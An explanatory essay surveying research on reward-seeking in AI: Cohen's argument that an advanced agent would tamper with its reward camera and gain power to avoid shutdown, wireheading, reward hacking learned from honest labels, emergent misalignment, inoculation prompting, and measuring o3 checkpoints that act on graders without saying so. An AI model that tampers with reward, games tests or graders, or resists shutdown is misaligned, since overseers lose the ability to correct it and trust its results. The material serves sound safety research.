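Even a model-free method can produce an agent that follows reward when it moves, but a simple network trained this way may only learn a habit. Suppose a gambling machine has two arms, one that pays a point with probability 0.75 and another that pays a point with probability 0.25. A network with no input, trained by policy gradient while the left arm is the better one, learns to pull that arm nearly every time. If the experimenter then stops the training and swaps the payoffs, the network keeps pulling the left arm, and its average falls from about 0.75 points to about 0.25. As Turner would expect, the habit that reward produced continues after the better payoff has moved. If training resumes, the network unlearns the habit slowly because it hardly ever tries the right arm.

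Now suppose the experimenter uses the same method to train a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. The network receives its past choices and rewards as input, and the experimenter occasionally swaps the arms' payoffs. This network can learn to detect swaps. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the payoffs have just changed. The worse arm fails to give a reward three times as often as the better one, so each failure triples the odds of a swap. The probability is 45% after four failures in a row and 71% after five. The network therefore switches arms after the fifth failure, even though its weights have not changed since training ended.

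An agent that plans with an explicit model of the rewards can adapt even faster. If someone tells it about the swap, it calculates that the right arm is now worth 0.75 and the left arm 0.25, and switches at once. The rats did something similar when they approached the salt lever as soon as their bodies needed salt.

Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because it produces a network that can learn. *Meta-learned models of cognition* builds on mathematical results showing that meta-learning can produce learning algorithms that are optimal by Bayes' rule. "Model-free" therefore describes the training method, and the trained network may still model its rewards and plan for them, just as people can plan even though the evolution that produced them can't.

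The example shows that we can't infer that an agent will ignore reward just because its training method was model-free. It doesn't quite show that the recurrent network wants reward in Turner's sense, because pulling the better arm is both the task and the way to get the reward, so the network never has to choose between them. A fixed rule such as "change arms after five failures" would also produce much the same behavior without estimating anything.

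### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued the opposite in 2022 in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen explained the argument on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

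He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and its reward will match the number on the paper. The agent then has a reason to keep a high number in front of the camera and to stop anyone from removing it.

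The box measures exactly what people want, but the agent can still interfere with the physical process that delivers the reward. Any reward has to reach the agent through some such process, whatever the designer chooses to reward. Cohen therefore dislikes the phrase "specification gaming", which implies that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem.

The argument has six assumptions. Cohen himself gives cases in which most of them fail.

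| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | Narrow tasks that an agent can do well without working out a new goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Agents designed to expect the worst from anything new |
| It doesn't start out with an enormous bias towards the intended hypothesis | A chess program, for which "win the game" is much simpler than a theory about computers |
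| Experiments cost it little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its actions are varied enough that it could take control of its reward for good | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about rewards it gets before the door opens |
| A much more capable agent beats a less capable one if winning is possible | Cohen considers this one clearly true |

The third and fourth assumptions determine whether an agent will run the test. Suppose it normally earns 0.6 a step, gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, and could earn 1 a step if that hypothesis is right. The test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the agent cares about only five steps, including the test, it can expect to gain 0.1 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.16, which is less than the 0.6 it gives up. If it cares about 1,000 steps, it can expect to gain about 40. But if it gives the camera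 hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, the expected gain over 1,000 steps is about 0.0004, which is again less than 0.6.

A short horizon is therefore one way to prevent tampering. The podcast AXRP (2025) discusses training that optimizes each step separately, where a person sets the reward by considering where the step may lead. Its host, Daniel Filan, explains that tampering usually takes steps that bring a benefit only later. If the person doesn't approve of those steps, training never strengthens them. Cohen warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might still have a reason to break the clock if it could do so within an hour and a half, so that the hour never officially ended.

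The third assumption is harder to judge for a general-purpose agent. Cohen thinks that an agent which already has to understand cameras and computers can add the camera hypothesis to its model of the world without making it much more complex. In a related argument, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) concludes that policies which get nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, and so are simple in a precise mathematical sense. This would favour reward-seeking if training tends to find short programs. Ilya Sutskever has argued that neural networks generalize well because they come close to favouring short programs, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they do.

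The last two assumptions concern how much damage tampering would do. According to Cohen, an agent that merely fixed its own reward at the maximum would risk someone switching it off, so its best plan would be to gain enough power to prevent that. Even an agent that was almost certain of its future reward could become slightly more certain by using more of the world's resources to protect it. If these two assumptions fail, the agent might still want reward but have no way to take control of it.

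### Cohen's reply to Turner

Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is about words. When he says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, someone else might say it simply wants to win. He thinks both describe the same thing, a program with a very strong bias towards one hypothesis about its reward.

The rest of Cohen's reply is about agents that must discover new goals as they go. An agent that meets one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do. It can then interfere with that observation. A chatbot that treats "perfect, that's great" as a sign of success could try to make its microphone pick up those words. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any human without trying to.

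The first of these arguments depends on what the agent takes reward to be evidence of, as De Font-Reaulx's proposal shows. His agent also treats reward as evidence, but of something else that it values, so it has no reason to fake the reward. Cohen's agent takes seriously the possibility that the reward signal itself is the goal. Both agents can learn and plan rationally despite these different starting assumptions, so the need to learn goals from observations doesn't settle whether an advanced agent will tamper with those observations.

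### What happens after the first press

An agent doesn't need a theory about its reward to start wireheading. If it presses the button by accident, a policy-gradient update makes pressing more likely. Suppose the trash robot earns 1 for binning trash and 10 for pressing the button, the baseline stays at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the robot starts with a 1% chance of pressing, one press raises this to about 6%, a second to 25% and a third to 56%. Binning trash earns exactly the baseline, so it doesn't change the policy.

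Training can reinforce a short circuit of this kind only if the agent uses it, because the update responds to the action the agent took and contains no information about how well a different action would have gone. Turner suggests keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand what pressing it would do, as parents keep cocaine away from an infant. That would work only if the designers knew every way to short-circuit the reward. In a real computer, a program could get a high reward by deceiving a sensor, rewriting the code that computes the reward or changing the reward value stored in memory.

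A machine that "wants reward" might want a high number in memory, or it might want a high output from the scoring code. The two numbers are usually the same, but a program with enough access could change one without the other. An agent might even care about a particular place in memory after developers had disconnected that place from training. Until they disconnect it, training can't distinguish this agent from one that cares about the code's output.

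In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter suggest a way to remove one reason for tampering. A standard agent predicts the rewards it will receive, including those from a reward function it has altered. Their agent scores every possible future with its current reward function. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each diamond it collects and nothing for rocks. It has time either to collect three diamonds or to change the reward function so that rocks also earn 1 point each and then collect ten rocks. A standard agent predicts 3 points from the first plan and 10 from the second, so it tampers. Their agent gives the second plan 0 points, so it collects the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues found this difference in a simulated world of rocks and diamonds. But the design wouldn't stop Cohen's agent from covering the camera, because the current reward function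 would also give a high score to the number on the paper.

### Too much sculpting or too little

Byrnes agrees with Turner that an agent can want things other than reward, but worries about what happens if it keeps learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers a future actor-critic agent that works roughly as he believes the brain does. The actor comes up with plans, and the critic estimates how much reward each plan will bring. The agent chooses plans that the critic rates highly, so Byrnes regards the critic's learned estimates as the agent's desires.

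Such an agent learns in two ways. It improves its model of the world, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Its desires also change in response to reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Together, these make its desires match the reward function more and more closely, including the mistakes in it. If the reward depends on human approval, an agent that keeps learning could eventually favour kidnapping people's families to force them to approve. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting and counts wireheading as a special case. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he warns that such an agent would cooperate only while cooperating served its interests.

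One remedy is to stop changing the agent's desires at some point while it goes on learning about the world. Byrnes thinks that stopping all such changes after a set time would be too crude. It would work if the agent learned what its designers intended before it learned to exploit mistakes in the reward function. But an agent might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people show their annoyance only when they catch it. Stopping early would then preserve the desire not to get caught.

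Even a good desire might be too crude if learning stopped early. Byrnes imagines designers who find the concept "human flourishing" in an AI's network, make it the AI's strongest desire and keep it from fading. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology could create situations in which those associations conflict. The AI would lack the social instincts that a person could consult in such a situation. One reader replied that language models might get reasonable moral intuitions from the culture they learn from, since people's moral ideas also come partly from culture. Byrnes expects the AI to make serious mistakes in these situations but admits that he has no crisp argument for this.

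Byrnes sees more promise in blocking some changes of desire and allowing others. An AI might do this for itself by avoiding certain experiences, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to acquire a desire for cigarettes. This would protect bad desires as well as good ones, depending on what the AI happened to learn first. An AI also won't necessarily resist such changes, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older.

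A reward function could also change learned values only in certain situations. Byrnes believes that people learn compassion mainly when others are present, and don't unlearn it when others are absent. This might explain why he would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know. An AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour has no such protection, and each time it breaks a rule without anyone noticing, it learns that breaking rules brings reward. Byrnes offers no complete design based on this idea.

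### When each side is right

The type of algorithm matters most when a system searches for reward while it runs. A program that generates sixteen answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest is optimizing that score, whatever goals the language model that wrote the answers has. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, also searches for winning moves, but it considers only legal moves, so it cannot plan an attack on its own computer. Turner's account applies best to policies that do little such searching and learned in settings where a fixed way of acting worked well. When the source of reward keeps changing during training, as it did for the recurrent network, a policy gains much more from keeping track of reward.

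His argument about untried actions is strongest when an agent learns only from what it has done. Cohen points out that evolution couldn't prepare people for sperm banks before they existed. A training program with a good model of the world could instead invent situations and train the policy on them. If one included an unguarded reward button, the policy could learn to press it without having touched a real one. Whether it did would depend on how much reward the model assigned to pressing it, so designers who can inspect the imagined rewards have a chance to intervene.

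How much the agent knows about its training also matters. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. That is a fair question about a network that has only seen mazes, but a language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked this, and that RLHF might well strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already had from pretraining. Only experiments can show how often this happens. Byrnes suggests that an agent could also use its knowledge of training to protect a desire for something other than reward.

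A network whose weights are frozen after deployment can't come to want reward through further updates. It may still seek reward if it learned to do so during training, and Cohen's argument applies if it still treats something it observes as evidence of what to aim at. An agent that keeps updating its weights also faces the danger that Byrnes describes. Every short circuit it finds can change what it wants, even if it wanted only clean floors when it was deployed.

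## Why can the same reward produce different values?

A reward depends on what an agent does, not why, so the trash robot earns the same reward for binning trash whichever of its two possible goals it has. If two goals lead to the same actions during training, the rewards favour neither, and the difference may appear only when the agent meets a new situation. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

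### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels generated by a program, and in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

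The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Unlike a reward hacker, the CoinRun agent got a low score, and its reward function wasn't faulty.

An agent that runs through a level will pick up some coins by accident, which can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. It also kept moving to the right after it passed the coin.

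During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same 10 points, so another 100,000 levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. An agent that always ran right and picked up half of the misplaced coins by accident would lose only 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level on average. The effect of such a small difference supports Christiano's view that a small advantage in reward can matter over a long training run. The new levels don't need to cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

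### Why one end and not another

When two goals earn the same rewards in training, something other than the rewards must determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn whichever goal is easier for the network to recognize or gives more frequent signs of progress. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In a maze that instead held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The rewards had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns. Researchers call this kind of tendency an inductive bias.

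Another agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had. The agent in the example by Marklund and colleagues got stuck at a means because it was rewarded for that means, but this agent pursued keys even though it was rewarded only for opening chests.

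It can be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned, even with access to its network. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a separate value function, which the training program used to correct the policy, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin. The value function gave the highest values to situations near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so someone who looked only at those values might have wrongly concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times. The agent that Byrnes imagines uses its value estimates to choose between plans, so they should predict its behaviour better than they did here.

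One might also doubt that a program that runs to the right has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a small simulated grid, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in more complex settings.

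### Honest answers that taught cheating

The CoinRun agent failed when the test differed from training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a language model cheated more after training on honest answers alone, even though the test used the same kind of problems as training. Ariana Azarbal ran the experiments, mentored by Turner, who had suggested that something like this might happen.

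The model, GPT-4o-mini, had to write short programs. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might demand 20 as the smallest of the numbers 10, 20 and 0. An honest program fails such a test, while a dishonest one contains a special rule that returns 20 for exactly those numbers. The researchers made their training data in four steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special rules for wrong ones. It cheated 28% of the time.
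2. They generated ten answers to each problem and looked for honest ones.
3. They removed any remaining cheats with the help of another language model and checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. They trained the model to imitate these honest answers, including the reasoning before them, but left out the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When the researchers trained it on the honest answers and kept the instruction, it cheated less often than before.

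The reasoning seems to be responsible. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the training examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered working around the wrong test and then wrote a correct program. Training on that example makes the correct program more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to think about working around the test.

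Training can make a model better at resisting cheating and still make it cheat more, if it also makes the model consider cheating more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model considers cheating in 10% of its answers and goes through with it in half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. After training, it considers cheating in 50% of its answers and goes through with it in a fifth of those, so it cheats 10% of the time. If it had considered cheating in 90% of its answers both before and after training, the same improvement in resisting would have reduced its cheating from 45% to 18%.

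The results for other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. These effects across different models also make subliminal learning, in which language models pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, a less likely explanation, because it seems to work mainly between copies of the same model.

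The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and it covered only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers had not run the obvious control, which is to train on the programs without the reasoning. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

Turner thinks the result supports his claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. One reader objected that the experiment supports a narrower claim about the reasoning a model writes down. Training makes the written words more likely, but the easiest way to do that could be to strengthen a different computation from the one that first produced them.

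### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

What a model learns from an action can affect its behavior far beyond the task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and later work found it in models trained on examples of reward hacking.

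In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of the same problem in realistic reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to reward hack also misbehaved in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main measurements. Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks by itself as an agent. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

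The training program rewarded the same kind of hack in both cases, but the hack's meaning depended on whether it was allowed. A model that cheats against its user's wishes is behaving like the dishonest characters in the text it learned from, who tend to do other bad things too, whereas a model that cheats with permission is following instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that permission works because it breaks an association between cheating and general bad conduct that the model learned in pretraining.

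### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted trait during training so that the model is less likely to learn it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this on two harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate Spanish, all-capitals answers to short mathematics problems. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem. When they removed the instruction and asked about other things, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to speak Spanish with almost no capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, since the instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals.

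Tan and colleagues then trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including examples of reward hacking. When the instruction was removed after training, these models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained in the usual way, but they still showed the narrow behavior the examples had taught them.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait more likely before training, so training changes the network less. In imitation training, an example changes the network more when the network gave it a lower probability. In a policy with one adjustable score for each choice, an example raises the score of the choice it shows by the learning rate times one minus that choice's current probability. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of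 the time with it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score for Spanish rises by 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 in the first case and by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 in the second. The instruction doesn't change how likely the capitals are, so the model still learns them.

Several findings support this explanation. An irrelevant instruction doesn't work, and neither does one with similar wording that leaves out the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions of this kind worked as inoculation only after this training. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, reports that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour before training. Developers can therefore compare instructions without training a model on each.

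In the perfect-labels experiment, by contrast, the training examples contained more talk of passing tests than the prompt gave reason for, so the network had to change to make that talk likely. Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the method by generating answers with instructions that discouraged misbehaviour and training on them with instructions that allowed it. This taught models to resist misbehaviour even when the instructions allowed it.

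In reinforcement learning, the model doesn't imitate fixed examples, so the explanation is slightly different. Suppose a model sometimes follows instructions when it reasons about coding problems, and sometimes looks for ways around them. If the prompt forbids hacking, the model might hack in 1% of its attempts when it reasons in the first way and 20% when it reasons in the second. The second way then brings more reward, so training makes it more common. If the prompt allows hacking, the model might hack in 40% of its attempts either way. Both ways of reasoning then bring the same reward, so training strengthens the hack without favouring disobedience. These numbers are made up, and a real network may not divide so neatly. The example also shows a drawback of the method, which is that a model with permission hacks far more often during training.

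### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculation teaches a model how to behave when the instruction is present, and developers hope it has little effect on behavior when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues tested how well this holds. They mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless questions whose answers fit the life of Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, models asked to use this format said their name was Hitler 31% of the time.

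The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this largely or completely suppressed the false identity when no instruction was present. When the researchers put the instruction back, the nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but made others give this answer up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring back the false identity. With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought it back, so it is difficult to generalize from either case.

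Other remedies have the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When they asked it to format its answers like Python code, 22.3% were misaligned. The standard test can't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well except around code, just as the training levels in CoinRun couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to pursue the coin from one that had learned to go right.

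Inoculation may have worked so well in Anthropic's training because the model learned from its own answers rather than another model's, and because it wrote out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each factor separately by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so. They then asked the models unrelated questions with the same instruction in place.

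| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with the reasoning removed afterwards | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Both features reduced the problem, but neither removed it. Learning from its own answers did not help a third model, Qwen3-32B. The reasoning may help because it gives a harmless motive for the wrong answer, which is that the user asked for one. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how many hidden cues remain in models that companies have inoculated that way.

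A prompt's wording only partly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the network's internal activity under different prompts, just before it answered. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activity closer to that of the original instruction, and this similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than any comparison of the texts alone. This could help developers search for dangerous prompts, provided they know the original instruction.

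### Hiding a trait or removing it

Anyone who uses an inoculated model can type the inoculation instruction, or something like it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tried to prevent this by using an instruction that nobody can type. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent this token until the model treated it as a name for the unwanted trait. They then used the token as the inoculation instruction and deleted it before testing.

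In Africa and Holmes's main tests, the models learned from reckless advice about sports, money or medicine, or from odd tastes in art. In the cases where the test was informative, typing the English instruction after a standard form of inoculation made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 8% with the deleted token. But the deleted-token method failed for flattery and harassment, and it hid the trait without removing it. When Africa and Holmes used the network's weights to search for text that would restore the behaviour, they largely succeeded with one model, partly succeeded with another and failed with the third.

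An earlier use of the idea had a similar weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to link bad behavior to a special "quarantine" token in a stage between pretraining and later training. Every related cue the researchers tested made misaligned answers more common. English synonyms for the token often had this effect, and so did prompts that negated the instruction, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

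Developers can also try to separate the unwanted trait inside the network. In gradient routing, the training program sends the changes caused by suspicious examples into an extra set of parameters, which developers delete before release. This removes more of the trait, but in Africa and Holmes's tests it also removed more of what two of the three models were supposed to learn. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small added network, called an adapter, that brings out the trait during training. This helps because instructions often fail to bring out the trait, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. But when Africa and Holmes tested such an adapter on the sports advice, it erased the desired trait along with the unwanted one.

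According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has already used inoculation despite these limits, in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### What a network brings to its training

Even a network that starts from random numbers has biases, such as the preference for colour over shape. A language model has many more, because pretraining has taught it which kinds of behaviour go together in people and in fictional characters. The experiment with Alice and Bob is the clearest evidence that such associations affect later learning, because the training data and the instruction stayed the same and only an earlier lesson changed what the model learned from them.

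Tan and colleagues also trained models to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models then gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Since the examples contained no malice to generalize from, the connection between odd tastes and misalignment presumably came from earlier training, perhaps from texts in which odd tastes mark a character as strange or hostile.

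Models with different histories can also learn different things from the same examples. Africa and Holmes trained three models on one set of reward hacks without any inoculation. All three learned to game their instructions, scoring 78 out of 100 (Qwen), 81 (Gemma) and 44 (OLMo). The researchers tested for wider misbehaviour by asking unrelated questions along with an instruction that called for the unwanted trait. Training raised the share of misaligned answers from 12.0% to 30.4% in Qwen, but only from 11.8% to 12.7% in Gemma, and OLMo gave none before or after. So a model can learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. The three models differ in too many ways to tell which part of their history caused the different results.

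Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation is less effective the more strongly a model already associates a behaviour with bad character. With the right cue, inoculated models trained on the Hitler data claimed to be Hitler almost every time, while those trained on insecure code gave up to 31% misaligned answers and those trained on obvious lies gave 11.6%. These results fall in the expected order, but the comparison is rough because the first figure counts claims to be Hitler and the other two count misaligned answers. On the same questions about general misbehaviour, the models trained on the Hitler data gave only 13% misaligned answers, which doesn't fit the order.

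Earlier training also affects which motives a reward can reinforce, because pretraining and the first rounds of tuning largely determine which motives arise at the start. This influence may fade, because a long run of reinforcement learning could gradually replace the model's initial habits. Measurements of how much models attend to their graders as training continues offer some evidence about how long the influence lasts.

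### How much of this is new?

Turner sees the perfect-labels experiment as a success for the view of reward he published in 2022. He wrote that few people before then had thought that the reason for an action controls what a model learns from it. Oliver Daniels objected in the comments that researchers had long discussed policies that receive high reward for the wrong reasons. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of this problem back to at least 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano wrote about it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in detail in 2019. Daniels added that the usual stories about deceptive AI also require that training strengthens the thoughts that led to reward.

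He is right about the general idea, but the older accounts mostly concern a goal that earns reward during training and fails in other situations. In CoinRun, going right reliably got the coin as long as the coin was on the right. In the perfect-labels experiment, cheating earned no reward, because the researchers had removed every answer that cheated. The model still learned to cheat, as a by-product of training on the reasoning that came before honest answers. More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun, but it is not clear that this would have helped here, since the test problems were no different from the training problems.

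Designers had mainly tried to control what an agent learned by changing the reward or the range of situations. Inoculation prompting lets them change the model's reason for acting while leaving both alone, although the suppressed behaviour may return when the right cue appears.

Daniels thinks the important open question is how much the result of reinforcement learning depends on the path it takes. If training always ended with the simplest policy that fits the rewards, a model's early reasons for acting would matter little after a long enough run. To test this, researchers could continue the perfect-labels experiment by giving ordinary reinforcement learning to the model that had learned to cheat from honest answers, removing every answer that cheats, and seeing whether the cheating disappears.

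## Does more reinforcement learning make models pursue the grader?

If a long run of reinforcement learning gradually replaces a language model's early habits, the model might develop a habit of working out what the grader rewards. That habit helps with nearly every training task, from repairing a program to writing a polite letter. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a way to look for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

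A reward optimizer in Turner's sense would leave a task unfinished if that earned it the reward. A reward-seeker doesn't have to go that far, and may do excellent work as long as that scores well. The grader may also be a test's scorer or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model may think about graders when it writes code but ignore them in conversation, so Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking separately for each type of task.

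### Two models that earn the same reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it can't finish a task, and the grader gives 1 for an honest admission and 0 for a false claim of success. A model that values honesty earns 1. A model that works out what the grader checks for also earns 1, so the reward favours neither. More varied levels fixed the CoinRun agent's problem, but more varied tasks help less with a competent reward-seeker, which works out what each new grader rewards and earns those points too. If it guesses wrong, the lost points may only teach it more about graders. The two models behave differently only where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, or where there is no grader.

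Reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer can miss reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the network saved at different points in training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of these checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%.

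Researchers could also state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models may suspect a trap. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that choice. Anyone who saw only its answer would have thought it was loyal to users.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further. For each false claim, they trained the model to predict the text of about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, as in pretraining. A language model wrote these documents, which included news articles, memos and academic papers that treated the claim as an established fact. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers. They never describe how an AI system responds, because the model might simply copy a response it had read about.

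If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style and then adopts it, that doesn't show the model is pursuing the grader, because it may have concluded that users like the style too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law preferred a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. The final method therefore uses two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers one style and a rival authority prefers the opposite, and the other learns the reverse.

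The four authorities are an OpenAI program that grades code during reinforcement learning, the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law in the form of a fictional Digital Code Clarity Act. EU law is a control, since a model has little reason to think of it while writing code. The styles are choices in the programming language Python that have no right answer:

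- building a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop
- using single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping at once

For each style and each pair of authorities, the researchers calculate

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R))

R₁ is the share of programs that use the style when the copy believes the grader prefers it and the rival doesn't. R₂ is the share when the copy believes the reverse. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference over the rival's.

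Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 40%. The odds are 4 and 2/3, so Δ = ln 4 − ln(2/3) = ln 6, or about 1.79. If the shares were 99% and 95%, only 4 percentage points apart, the odds would be 99 and 19 and Δ would still be about 1.65. Δ can therefore be large even when the model already uses a style almost all the time. A share of 0% or 100% would make Δ infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary program of each kind to every count.

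### Models with known targets

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that authority and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own aim, and trained it on the result. On 100 short Python problems, the method correctly identified the authority each model was trained to please every time. When the grader and the users swapped preferences, the grader-pleasing model's share of comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points.

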